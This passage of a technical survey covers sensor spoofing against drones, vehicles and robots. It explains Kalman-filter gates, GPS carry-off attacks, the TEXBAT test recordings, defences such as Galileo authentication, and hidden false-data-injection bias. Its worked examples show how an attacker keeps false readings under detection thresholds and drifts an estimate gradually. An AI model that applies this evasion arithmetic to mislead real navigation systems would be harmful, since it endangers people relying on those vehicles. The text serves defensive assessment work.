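# Spoofed sensor data against autonomous agents, and the attackers that assurance tests assume

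## How sensor readings become beliefs, and where false readings enter

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or an agent that depends on one, accept a false observation as genuine. An agent here is a vehicle, drone, robot or software controller that chooses its actions based on its own observations. Even if their software works as intended, a drone that receives a false satellite position can fly to the wrong place, and a car whose laser scanner registers a nonexistent vehicle may brake hard on an empty road.

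Research on sensor spoofing began with satellite navigation and now also covers cameras, laser scanners, radar, motion sensors and the messages that agents send one another. Developers and regulators want evidence that an agent can withstand such attacks, often for an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in stated conditions). Much of that evidence comes from tests, and every test depends on assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. Judging those assumptions requires knowing how a false reading leads to a wrong action.

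### Spoofing, jamming, faults and hacking

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), describe spoofing as a chain. The attacker feeds false data to a sensor, the perception software uses the data to form a wrong estimate of the world, and planning and control turn that estimate into a dangerous movement. The survey leaves out jamming, which drowns out a sensor's signal and leaves no usable observation. Jamming gives the attacker little control over what the vehicle does next and is generally easy to notice.

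Aviation shows the difference well, because aircraft often meet both. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA's *GPS Interference*, describe flights that first enter an area of jamming, where the crew sees a loss of signal, and then an area of spoofing, where the receiver treats the false signal as legitimate. The line is less clean from inside the cockpit. According to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), an avionics manual, a spoofer that only partly captures a receiver produces effects much like jamming, while full capture without detection can give misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. The effects may in fact last longer than that: the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* quotes an FAA warning that they can persist after the spoofing has stopped. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite systems, of which GPS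 is one.)

A fault can produce the same false number as an attack. *Foundational PNT Profile* (McCarthy, Li-Baboud and colleagues, 2023), a US government guide to managing the risks of satellite positioning and timing, therefore covers natural, manufactured, intentional and unintentional disruptions together. Unlike a fault, an attacker can choose the size and timing of the error with the system's checks in mind. Even against faults, the usual protection has gaps. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, describes a mode that switches between sensors before their data reach the position software. This helps when a sensor stops sending data, but not when it sends data too inaccurate for the rest of the system to handle.

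Under what Xu and colleagues call the standard threat model in spoofing research, the attacker can only alter the vehicle's surroundings or interfere with its sensor data. He cannot open the vehicle, change its configuration or install malware. He also cannot attack its computers through software flaws, internal networks or communication protocols, as an ordinary hacker would.

### From reading to action

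Most agents process their observations in stages. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes much the same stages for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. A phantom car is a convenient example for following them.

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and outputs a cloud of points, some of which are false during a spoofing attack. Perception software groups the false points and labels them as a car. Meanwhile, localization estimates the agent's own position from satellite signals, motion sensors, maps or landmarks. Tracking links detections of the phantom car over time, which gives it an apparent speed and direction. Prediction extends its path a few seconds ahead, planning picks a manoeuvre to avoid it, and control turns the manoeuvre into braking and steering. In the PX4 autopilot, the controllers that keep a drone stable run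 at 400 cycles a second.

An error can become more serious as it passes through the software. A phantom object at medium distance gives a car no reason to brake at once, but if the object appears to move, the prediction software can place it directly in the car's path, and the planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision. An error can also disappear, for instance when a camera shows an empty road and the software gives the camera more weight. Zhang and colleagues use error propagation graphs to map how errors move through the software.

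Not every false reading passes through every stage. Xu and colleagues separate the agent's estimate of its own condition, such as position and velocity, from its estimate of the surroundings. False motion data can destabilize a drone through the controller, without any planning decision. A false position can make a drone's software place it inside a no-fly zone, and the planner then orders a landing. Errors can also feed back, because the agent's actions change what it senses next. In one attack the survey describes, a false position shifts the part of the camera image that the car searches for its traffic light, and the car runs a red light even though nobody has tampered with the camera.

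Both surveys exclude agents in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into commands. Xu and colleagues (2022) considered such systems not ready for commercial use, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) still classed them as unusual. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of agents, including robots that reason in language, keep memories and use tools. Perception is still the innermost layer in its scheme, and a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning and then to an unsafe plan.

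### Four ways in

A false observation can enter through the signal that reaches the sensor. Every sensor contains a transducer, a part that converts light, sound, pressure or radio waves into an electrical quantity. *Sensor Security* (2022) traces the problem to the transducer, which cannot distinguish a legitimate input from a fake one and passes both to electronics that accept them. Attackers can use counterfeit satellite signals, laser pulses that mimic a lidar's reflections, or sounds that vibrate the tiny moving mass inside a motion sensor.

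An attacker can also mislead an agent whose sensors work perfectly by changing the physical scene, for example with a sticker on a road sign, a printed object by the roadside or a car driven along a carefully chosen path. *Sensor Security* uses a pressure sensor to distinguish this from a false reading. An attacker who changes the pressure in the room leaves the sensor reporting it correctly, whereas one who injects a signal into the sensor's diaphragm makes the report false. Checking that a signal is authentic therefore does not protect against a staged scene.

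An attacker may alter a reading on the data link behind the sensor. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) includes attacks in which electromagnetic waves penetrate the wires between a sensor and its microcontroller. Li and colleagues list an attack that intercepts camera images before the operating system processes them. The electromagnetic attack can work from outside the vehicle, but intercepting images requires access next to the computer. Interception is therefore a borderline case of ordinary hacking, and a test that excludes "cyber attacks" may or may not cover it.

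Finally, the observation may come from another agent. In cooperative perception, vehicles or robots share sensor data or the objects they have detected, so a car can take account of a pedestrian around the corner. But a shared reading can be false, and the car may have no reading of its own to check it against. Zhang and colleagues leave network attacks on connected vehicles out of their survey but count collaboration between agents among the defences against spoofing, noting that it depends on communication quality and on assumptions about trust.

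### How the belief changes

However a false reading enters, it usually goes next to an estimator, the algorithm that updates the agent's belief. A belief is the agent's current estimate of the state of the world, together with its uncertainty. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) defines estimation as inferring the state from measurements using two models, one of how the state evolves and one of how the state gives rise to measurements. The first model can provide an estimate even without a new measurement. In Li's example, an aeroplane that was over Shanghai an hour ago and has been heading west since can be placed somewhere around Wuhan.

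The two models also let the estimator infer things that no sensor measures. Satellite navigation gives a vehicle's position but not the direction it points, so the estimator infers that direction from changes in position. False positions can therefore corrupt the estimated direction too.

A position predicted from motion sensors alone is useful for only a few seconds, according to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, documentation for another open-source autopilot. After that, the accumulated errors are too large, and the agent needs an outside reference such as GPS.

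The standard way to combine prediction and reading is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, explain it as a weighted average in which each value counts in proportion to the confidence one has in it. Confidence here means a small variance, the variance being the average squared error. For a single quantity, let m be the predicted value and P its variance, and let z be the sensor's reading and R the sensor's variance. Then:

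- gain: K = P / (P + R)
- new estimate: m + K(z − m)
- new variance: (1 − K)P

The gain K is the weight the estimator gives the reading. If the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, K approaches 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading. If the prediction is much more certain, K approaches 0 and the reading hardly changes the estimate. The innovation is z − m, the difference between the reading and the estimator's prediction of it.

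Suppose a vehicle is at 0 m. Its estimator correctly predicts 0 m with variance 1, and its position sensor also has variance 1, but an attacker makes the sensor report 2 m. The gain is 1/2, so the estimate moves to 1 m and the variance falls to 0.5. The estimate is now wrong by a metre, and the agent is more confident in it than it was in the correct prediction.

The extra confidence follows from the formulas. The new variance depends only on P and R, not on the reading z, so a false reading shrinks the uncertainty exactly as much as a true one. As Pei and colleagues state, the usual formulation assumes that sensors have random error but no systematic error. Averaging many readings reduces only random error, so it does not remove the systematic error that an attacker introduces by steadily supplying a false reading.

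Repeating the same false reading of 2 m makes the problem worse. The figures below apply if the vehicle is stationary, the filter adds no uncertainty between readings, and errors are normally distributed.

| False readings so far | Estimate | Variance | 95% range for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 0.50 | −0.39 to 2.39 m |
| 2 | 1.33 m | 0.33 | 0.20 to 2.46 m |
| 3 | 1.50 m | 0.25 | 0.52 to 2.48 m |

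The true position still lies inside the range after one reading but falls outside it after two, so a planner that bases its safety margin on that range keeps the margin around the wrong place. A real filter adds some uncertainty at each step, so its variance would level off rather than keep shrinking.

### The gate and what it accepts

Sensors sometimes produce bad readings, so engineers add an innovation gate, which checks each reading before the update and rejects it if its innovation is too large to be ordinary noise. In the one-dimensional case, the innovation has variance P + R, and the gate compares (z − m)² / (P + R) with a fixed limit. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) sets out how this ratio follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables, when the filter's assumptions hold. For a single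 measured quantity, the ratio is then below 3.84 for 95% of genuine readings.

The false reading of 2 m gives 4 / 2 = 2, so the gate accepts it. This gate accepts any single reading within about 2.77 m of the prediction, so one false reading can move the estimate by up to 1.39 m. An attacker can move it further in a series of small steps, because each step starts from the estimate that the previous one shifted.

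Designers can widen the limit to discard fewer genuine readings, but it then also accepts larger false ones. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) uses the 99% point instead for radio positioning, which would widen the gate in the example to about 3.64 m. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) presents a detector built specifically against spoofing, whose threshold is also set from the false alarm rate the user will tolerate. Such a threshold fixes how often the detector rejects genuine readings, but not how often it misses attacks, which depends on what the attacker sends.

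The gate's width also depends on the agent's own uncertainty. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) says the test has the advantage of not needing the true position, but relies on consistent estimates, meaning a filter whose stated uncertainty matches its real errors. Even a consistent filter becomes easier to move when it has gone without good readings for a while. If the prediction's variance has grown from 1 to 9, the gate accepts a reading up to 6.2 m away and the gain rises to 0.9, so one false reading can shift the estimate by more than 5 m. This is one reason to be wary of testing jamming and spoofing only separately.

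A reading that fails the filter's check can still affect its estimate. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes an autopilot whose filter at first ignores a GPS position outside its gate. If the mismatch lasts long enough, usually about seven seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. With another setting, it clips an excessive innovation to the edge of the gate instead of discarding it, so the reading still shifts the estimate. Both rules make sense if the GPS is accurate and the compass or motion sensors have drifted. But a spoofer who sustains the mismatch long enough to trigger the reset can make the filter adopt a false position.

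As a further safeguard, PX4 can run several estimators side by side on different combinations of motion sensors and compasses and select the most consistent one. This protects against a wider range of sensor errors but does little when all the estimators receive the same false satellite position.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, access, knowledge and means. For spoofing, the means include how precisely the attacker can place a false reading, how long they can sustain it, and how many sensors or agents they control. Each of these assumptions affects the outcome of the worked example.

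| Part | How it changes the example |
|---|---|
| Goal | To steer the vehicle, the reading must pass the gate. To deprive it of GPS, a rejected reading is enough. |
| Access | On the data link, an attacker may also falsify the accuracy figure that accompanies a reading. If the sensor's variance appears as 0.1, the gate still accepts 2 m, and the estimate moves to 1.82 m. |
| Knowledge | An attacker who knows the gate stays just under 2.77 m. One who guesses 3 m fails. |
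| Precision | If the attacker aims at 2 m with a scatter of 1 m, the gate stops about one first attempt in five. |
| Duration | One reading leaves the true position inside the 95% range. Two push it out. |
| Number controlled | With a second, honest sensor that reads 0 m, the estimate moves only 0.67 m. If the attacker controls both, it moves 1.33 m. |

Suppose a test team reports that its vehicle rejected spoofed positions. If the team used jumps of 3 m, the gate worked as intended, but the result gives no reason to expect it to reject jumps of 2 m. A reader cannot tell which jump size the team tested unless the report includes the threat model.

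*A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) defines existential, selective and universal security, which cover attacker goals ranging from disturbing a sensor's readings to injecting a precise waveform. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's precision and continuity as low, medium or high, and an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames cannot score high on continuity. Continuity matters because filters and trackers correct brief errors but not sustained ones. In one attack on trajectory prediction that they review, sustaining the error for six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one.

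A white-box attacker knows the target's internal workings, which for a learned model usually means having full access to the model. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to work from what he can observe. Zhang and colleagues found that many studies assume white-box access and that black-box versions of the attacks are usually weaker. Some of the assumptions are implausible. For example, one attack tunes a false GPS signal to the victim's own lidar image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

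Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is a weakness in a paper that claims a practical attack, but it is useful in a test of a defence. If that attacker fails, a less informed one with the same means will probably fail too. A failed black-box attack is much weaker evidence for the defence, because it may have failed only because the attacker guessed badly.

Published results are most limited for attacks on systems that use several sensors. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks on object detection or localization, of which researchers had evaluated only 4 against sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors' readings into one estimate. A camera may still detect an object that has vanished from the lidar data. Whether the other 55 attacks would work against a system with a second sensor that the attacker does not control is still an open question.

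## Counterfeit satellite navigation signals and the first spoofing test battery, from 2001

Research on spoofed sensors began with GPS, which most of the estimators described above need to correct their drift. A GPS receiver finds its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of sending, and the receiver multiplies each delay by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is not exact, so every distance contains the same unknown error. In 2011, Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, wrote the measured value, known as a pseudorange, as

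R = d + c·δ

where d is the true distance to the satellite, c is the speed of light and δ is the receiver's clock error. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and δ, so it needs at least four satellites.

These equations don't depend on where a signal came from. If an attacker delays all the signals by the same amount, only δ changes, so the receiver gets the wrong time but the correct position. If he delays them by different amounts, the computed position changes too. A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to about 300 m.

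Satellite signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. Their format is public so that manufacturers can build receivers, which means forgers can read it too. The broadcast data are also highly predictable. Military GPS signals use a secret code, but for decades civil signals carried no proof of origin. Tippenhauer and colleagues write that standard receivers did not check whether the broadcast data were plausible, so an attacker could invent satellite positions.

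### What the Volpe Center expected of an attacker

In May 1998 a presidential directive required the US Department of Transportation to study how far transport depended on GPS, and the department's Volpe Center did the study. According to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001), security concerns within the government delayed publication for months, and the department released the report on 10 September 2001.

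The Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) describes spoofing as harder than jamming and less likely, since a spoofer usually aims at a single user. It identifies no existing spoofing devices, but cites official reports of foreign interest in building them and notes that the necessary components were on sale. Military tests had spoofed some civil receivers, but there was no public information on how large the resulting errors were.

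The report listed several possible defences and rated a multi-element antenna, which measures the direction each signal comes from, as probably the best. Nobody had yet implemented or tested any of them for civil use. The report also stated that it covered vulnerabilities but not threats, so its assessment that spoofing was unlikely did not rest on a study of who might try it.

According to Humphreys, the GPS researcher Logan Scott conceded in 2003 that a spoofer would be difficult to build, but argued that someone with little expertise could download one and run it on ordinary hardware. This is largely what happened, as software that generates GPS signals later became publicly available and attackers no longer need to write their own.

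### The carry-off attack

A false signal can take over without causing an interruption because of the way a receiver follows a satellite. Each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver slides its own copy of the code along the incoming signal until the two match and their correlation, a measure of similarity, peaks. It then checks whether a slightly early or slightly late copy matches the signal better, and shifts towards the better match to stay on the peak as the satellite moves.

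In a carry-off attack, the false signal's peak starts out aligned with the genuine signal's peak. The attacker gradually raises the false signal's power until the receiver follows the false peak, then slowly shifts the signal's timing so that the receiver's calculated position or time drifts away from the truth. The Volpe report described the same technique, which militaries had long used to deceive radar.

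Because the false position starts at the true one and then moves slowly, it can also stay within the innovation gate described earlier.

A cruder attacker can jam the receiver until it loses the satellites and then send it false signals. This requires less precision but causes an outage, and often a sudden jump in the receiver's clock, either of which can raise an alarm. According to the Volpe report, the receiver's matching window is about 300 m wide, so an attacker could capture the receiver while knowing only roughly where it was. Capturing it without leaving obvious signs requires much better information about its position and speed.

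### Research spoofers and what they achieved

*Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, 2008) divided attackers into three levels. Much of the later literature uses this scheme.

| Level | Attacker's means | What can expose or stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simplistic | A commercial GPS signal simulator, not synchronized with the real satellites | Loss of signal or a jump in the receiver's clock |
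| Intermediate | A portable device that receives the real signals and transmits matching false ones | Comparing the direction of arrival at two or more antennas |
| Sophisticated | Several coordinated devices, one for each of the target's antennas | Cryptographic authentication only |

Simulators already worked against ordinary receivers. Tippenhauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a simulator in one truck to take over a receiver in another, although they first had to place an antenna by hand close to the receiver. A simulator could cost up to $400,000 in 2008, but renting one cost less than $1,000 a week. Humphreys and colleagues considered a simulator attack the most likely kind in the near term. Such an attack was easy to detect, yet four receiver manufacturers told them they had not added even basic countermeasures. The manufacturers doubted that the threat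 was serious.

The team built an intermediate spoofer to find out which parts of spoofing were hard. It contained a GPS receiver that calculated its own position and time from the real satellites. If the device sat close to the target's antenna, those values were nearly right for the target too, which solved the problem of aligning the false signals. The hardware was cheap, and the software was the difficult part. Virginia Tech's *Researchers raise uncomfortable questions by showing how GPS navigation devices can be duped* (2008) says building the equipment and experimenting with it took more than a year.

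An article in GPS World later reported that no civil receiver tested in the Texas laboratory had resisted an intermediate attack. The team always delivered the signals through a cable or inside a shielded enclosure. These tests are good evidence that receivers follow a well-aligned false signal, but they don't show how often an attacker could achieve that alignment over the air against a moving target. Shepard (2011), in *Characterization of Receiver Response to Spoofing Attacks*, developed test procedures to measure how aggressively a spoofer could shift the time and position reported by four representative civil receivers.

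Tippenhauer and colleagues studied what an attacker needs to spoof a receiver successfully. They assumed a strong attacker who knew where the victims were and could place several transmitters freely. They also attacked a civil receiver with a signal generator, varying the power, timing and assumed location to find how precise the false signals had to be to take over the receiver without making it lose lock. These limits depend on the receiver's design, so they are not a general measure of how difficult spoofing is.

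Their mathematical analysis applies more widely. An attacker can easily make any number of receivers report the same false location, but keeping the correct distances between their reported locations is much harder because only a few transmitter positions work. A vehicle can therefore check for spoofing by carrying several receivers at known distances from each other and testing whether their reported locations match those distances. An attacker with a single antenna would fail this check because all the receivers would report the same location.

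The paper also covers military GPS, where it assumes an attacker who cannot forge signals because the code is secret, but who can capture genuine signals, delay some of them and retransmit them. This replay attack is limited because the attacker cannot transmit a signal before receiving it.

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a US surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had brought it down by spoofing its GPS. The claim is disputed, and no public evidence has settled what happened. A Cornell researcher writing in GPS World recalled that his group and others at first discounted the claim because a secret military drone would presumably use the encrypted signal, and because guiding an aircraft to a landing would take a long sequence of convincing false positions. The Iranian account also seemed inconsistent, and the drone was visibly damaged. The researcher adds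 that his views changed abruptly in April 2012.

Experiments on civil vehicles gave firmer results. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2014) counted a drone as captured once the spoofer could eventually dictate its position and velocity estimates. They analysed attackers who try to avoid detection and attackers who do not, and simulated how a spoofer could steer a captured drone. In a field test, they captured a small helicopter drone and caused navigation errors from which it could not recover, but their control over it was rudimentary. Bringing a drone down is much easier than landing it at a chosen place, so the test does not show that the Iranian account is true.

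In June 2013 a University of Texas team also diverted a yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, by gradually overpowering the real signals with counterfeit ones. The ship appeared to the crew to be drifting off course, so they corrected for it. Because the team and its equipment were on board, they avoided most of the difficulty of aligning signals with a distant moving target.

### The Texas Spoofing Test Battery

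By 2012 researchers had proposed many ways of detecting spoofing but had few means of testing them. Anyone could test a detector on genuine signals, but testing it against a realistic attack required a spoofer, which was hard to build and not on sale. In September of that year, Humphreys, Bhatti and colleagues presented a set of recorded attacks that any laboratory could replay, in *The Texas Spoofing Test Battery*. The battery, known as TEXBAT, is free to download.

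The team first recorded genuine GPS signals from a fixed antenna and from a vehicle driving in Austin. They then replayed these recordings, combined them with the output of their spoofer, and recorded the mixture. Each of the six attacks lasts about seven minutes. About the first 100 seconds contain no spoofing, so the receiver under test can lock onto the genuine signals. The battery also includes the two clean recordings, so a tester can run the same receiver with and without the attack.

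In the table, "power" is the total power of the false signals divided by that of the genuine ones. A "time push" shifts the receiver's clock by 2 microseconds, equivalent to 600 m, and a "position push" shifts its position by 600 m.

| Recording | Receiver | Power | Main signs of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch from genuine to false signals | Fixed | Not applicable | A drop in received power, which a more careful attacker could avoid |
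| 2. Overpowered time push | Fixed | 10 times | Received power rises about sixfold |
| 3. Matched-power time push | Fixed | 1.35 times | Signal quality swings by a factor of ten |
| 4. Matched-power position push | Fixed | 1.1 times | Received power oscillates as the shift begins |
| 5. Overpowered time push | Moving | 9.8 times | As in 2, but harder to tell from natural variation |
| 6. Matched-power position push | Moving | 1.2 times | As in 4, but harder to tell from natural variation |

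Recording 1 assumes an attacker with physical access to the antenna, who can replace the genuine signals with his own. Because the genuine and false signals never mix, this attacker can avoid most of the signs that detectors look for. Humphreys and colleagues call this attack especially potent, although the recorded version is easy to notice.

In the other five recordings the genuine signals are still present, and the attacker must choose how strongly to overpower them. Ten times the power pushes the genuine signals down into the noise, but a receiver that measures total power will detect the increase. At nearly equal power, the counterfeit and genuine signals alternately reinforce and cancel each other, which distorts the correlation peak. Humphreys and colleagues conclude that a receiver can limit the attacker's options by monitoring both power and distortion.

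Low power also makes the takeover less reliable. In recording 3 the test receiver's clock moved by the full amount, but its reported position jumped about as the false signals pulled the receiver away from the real ones only with difficulty. In recording 4 at least one of the receiver's channels seems to have kept tracking the genuine satellite.

The assumptions about timing and position favour the attacker because the false signals arrive within metres of the correct alignment, as they would if he knew the antenna's location very well. The 2012 recordings also limit him, because the spoofer did not line up its radio waves, which are about 19 cm long, with the genuine ones at the target. The paper describes such alignment as practically impossible outside a laboratory, since the attacker would need to know the antenna's position to within centimetres.

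Humphreys (2012) counts a receiver as spoof-resistant if, in every test of the battery, it either detects the spoofing or is unaffected by it. He had recommended to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in July 2012 that this kind of certification be required for drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kg) and for navigation and timing systems in critical infrastructure.

The rule requires success on every recording, but as worded it sets no limit on false alarms, so a receiver that always reported spoofing would pass. Testers can catch such a receiver with the two clean recordings. However, those recordings come from one fixed site and one drive through Austin, so they cover few of the reflections from buildings (multipath) that resemble an attack.

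### What the recordings leave out

Humphreys and colleagues limited the battery to methods that work on the signal from a single antenna. A recording from one antenna doesn't capture the directions the signals came from, so it cannot test a receiver that compares directions. Testing such a receiver would require a large radio-shielded chamber or an outdoor site. The original battery also covers only one civil GPS signal, so a receiver that uses several frequencies or satellite systems may have defences or weaknesses that the recordings don't test.

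Because the attacks are fixed in advance, the recorded spoofer cannot respond to the receiver, for example by slowing down when it is about to trigger an alarm. The 2008 paper had already considered an attacker who takes hours, but the recordings last only seven minutes, so they cannot show how a receiver would cope with such an attack.

Some signs of spoofing in the original recordings came from defects in the spoofer. Humphreys reports in *TEXBAT Data Sets 7 and 8* that an error had made the frequency of the false signals differ slightly from that of the genuine ones. A detector developed on those recordings could learn to recognize this fault and then miss a spoofer without it. Developers also use the recordings to build detectors. More than 130 users had downloaded some or all of them by September 2014, including the receiver manufacturers u-blox and NovAtel. A good score on the recordings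 is weaker evidence if the designers tuned their detector on the same attacks.

The laboratory corrected the error and added two recordings in August 2015. Recording 7 is a time push in which the waves of the false and genuine signals are aligned, which the 2012 paper had described as impracticable in the field. The team aligned them by combining the signals digitally. The false signal takes over at the start while the combined signal keeps a constant strength, so a receiver cannot detect the takeover by checking for a change in strength. The clock error then grows to about 1.27 microseconds. The same receiver could pass all six original tests and fail this one.

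Recording 8 uses the same attack against a receiver that relies on unpredictable data in the signal. The spoofer guesses each bit while it is still arriving and corrects the guess as it receives more of the bit. About 50 microseconds after the start of a bit, the guess is almost always right. A bit lasts 20 milliseconds, so the evidence of forgery is in the first 0.25% of it.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an early user of TEXBAT, later published its own battery, OAKBAT, which covers Galileo (the European satellite system) as well as GPS, so it can test receivers that use both. Like TEXBAT, OAKBAT is a set of recordings, so the attacker cannot react to the receiver.

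Both batteries test only the receiver, so a failure does not show that the agent would move dangerously. If a receiver passes by raising an alarm, the agent still needs a safe way to carry on without GPS, and the recordings cannot test whether it has one.

### Which defence stops which attacker

The defence that followed most directly from TEXBAT was monitoring power and distortion together. Wesson, Evans and Humphreys (2013) used the recordings to develop such a detector. Power monitors also react to jamming, and distortion monitors to severe multipath, so the combination gives fewer false alarms than either alone. The combination works against attackers whose signals mix with the genuine ones, but an attacker who controls the antenna cable can avoid both checks.

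Cryptographic authentication works at the source of the signal. Galileo's version, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), has operated since 24 July 2025 and is free worldwide to anyone with a receiver that supports it. Each satellite uses a secret key to compute short codes, which it adds to its navigation data, and the system publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the data until the key arrives, then checks that the codes match. A forger learns the key too late to use it, provided that the receiver's clock is roughly right.

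OSNMA therefore stops an attacker who invents navigation data, including one who uses an ordinary signal simulator. It does not prove when or where a signal was sent, so an attacker can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it with its valid codes, which is called meaconing. The Volpe report raised this objection to authentication bits in 2001. An attacker can also try to guess the bits as they arrive, as in recording 8, or jam Galileo and spoof GPS in the hope that the receiver will fall back on GPS.

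A stronger design puts the unpredictable element into the ranging code, the part of the signal that the receiver uses to measure distance. According to the 2008 paper, this would make a receiver practically immune except in the short interval before it can verify the code, but the necessary changes to the satellites' signals were extremely unlikely in the short term. Chimera, a proposal of this type for GPS, had not entered regular service by 2026. Japan's regional satellite system, QZSS, has broadcast signatures since 2024 that let suitable receivers check GPS and Galileo navigation data. Like OSNMA, these signatures protect the data but leave the timing open to manipulation.

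Checks on the direction of arrival need no change to the satellites. Real signals come from different parts of the sky, while those from a single spoofer all come from one place, even if they are perfect copies. A receiver with two or more antennas can detect this by comparing the phase of each signal at each antenna. It can also catch a simple replay that OSNMA would accept, but it does not stop an attacker with a separate, coordinated transmitter for each antenna. Receivers with several antennas are on the market in 2026, but they cost more and take up more room, which matters for small drones and cheap vehicles.

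Inertial cross-checks compare GPS with the movement that the agent's own motion sensors measure. They detect sudden jumps and false manoeuvres, regardless of where the signal came from. In 2008 Humphreys and colleagues estimated that a receiver with a stable clock and very good motion sensors could resist an intermediate attacker for several hours. The sensors in an ordinary drone drift far too much to provide that protection.

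*Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) presents a more sensitive check that works with one antenna and low-cost motion sensors. It uses the phase of the radio wave, which registers movements of centimetres or less. Bumps in the road constantly move a vehicle by about that much, and a distant attacker cannot predict these movements well enough to reproduce them in the fake signal. However, the method needs more precise GPS processing than most vehicles have, and it could miss a replay device mounted on the vehicle, because the device would move with it.

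A basic inertial check is the most widespread of these defences, because many agents already carry motion sensors and compare their readings with GPS in their estimators. An attacker can evade this check by keeping the false drift smaller than the motion sensors' own plausible error.

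## Limits on what a hidden bias can do to an estimate, from 2009

From 2009, control theorists studied mathematically how much harm an attacker can do with false readings that pass every check. They made assumptions about what the attacker knows and which sensors he controls, then calculated how far he could move an estimate before a detector reacted. The proofs depend on those assumptions, some of which are hard to defend for spoofing.

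### False readings that agree with each other

The work began with power grids. A control centre estimates the state of a grid, mainly the voltage angles at its junctions, from a large number of meter readings. In a simplified linear model,

y = Cx + noise

where x is the list of unknown quantities, y is the list of readings, and the matrix C gives what each meter would read in any given state. The centre picks the x that fits the readings best. It then compares the actual readings with the ones the fitted state predicts, and suspects bad data if the total mismatch, called the residual, exceeds a limit.

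Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can shift the estimate without changing the residual. The attacker chooses any error c and adds Cc to the readings. The centre then receives C(x + c) plus the usual noise, which is what untampered meters would report if the true state were x + c. The estimate therefore shifts by c, and a stricter limit on the residual would not help.

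Two cars can show the effect, with car A at 0 m and car B at 20 m. Each car reports its position from satellite navigation, and a radar on car A measures the gap between them. This gives three slightly noisy readings for two unknown positions.

| Case | A's reading | B's reading | Radar gap | Estimated positions | Mismatch at each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1 m | 20.0 m | 20.2 m | 0.0 and 20.1 m | 0.1 m |
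| 5 m added to A only | 5.1 m | 20.0 m | 20.2 m | 3.3 and 21.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 5 m added to A and B | 5.1 m | 25.0 m | 20.2 m | 5.0 and 25.1 m | 0.1 m |

The radar measures only the gap between the cars, so adding 5 m to one car's position creates a mismatch with the radar. Adding 5 m to both produces a larger error but no extra mismatch, and the radar appears to confirm the false positions. This would be difficult to do by radio, since Tippenhauer and colleagues found that few transmitter locations preserve the correct distances between spoofed receivers, but an attacker on the data link would not face that constraint.

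With m readings and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 sensors can construct a hidden attack. In the example, the attacker needs two of the three sensors, and any two will do. An attack on a grid can require far fewer sensors than the formula gives, because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. In the longer 2011 version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and could usually give one unknown a false value of their choice by altering 10 of them.

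According to the 2009 paper, the attacker must know C, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only in the control centre. He must also alter meters that are often physically protected. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. The theorem proves that the check can miss a bias, but it doesn't establish how often anyone could exploit this.

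### How far a hidden error can grow over time

The grid estimate starts afresh with each set of readings. An agent's innovation gate, however, can reject a sudden 5 m shift even if all the sensors agree, so the attacker has to move the estimate gradually.

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed a system with a Kalman filter, a feedback controller and a failure detector. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker who controls some of the sensors to destabilize the system without setting off the detector. On their web page for the paper, they note that the printed proof of one theorem is wrong, although the theorem is correct, and provide a replacement proof.

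If a stationary agent's filter has a gain of 0.2, makes ten updates a second and has a gate slightly wider than 1 m, an attacker can make every reading 1 m higher than the filter's prediction. Each update then moves the estimate by 0.2 m, so it drifts by 2 m a second and is wrong by 120 m after a minute. The gate never trips because the innovation stays at 1 m. If the agent is a drone trying to hover, its controller will cancel the apparent movement by flying the drone at 2 m a second in the opposite direction.

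Now add an honest second position sensor with the same gain. When the estimate is wrong by e, this sensor's innovation is −e, so each update changes the error by
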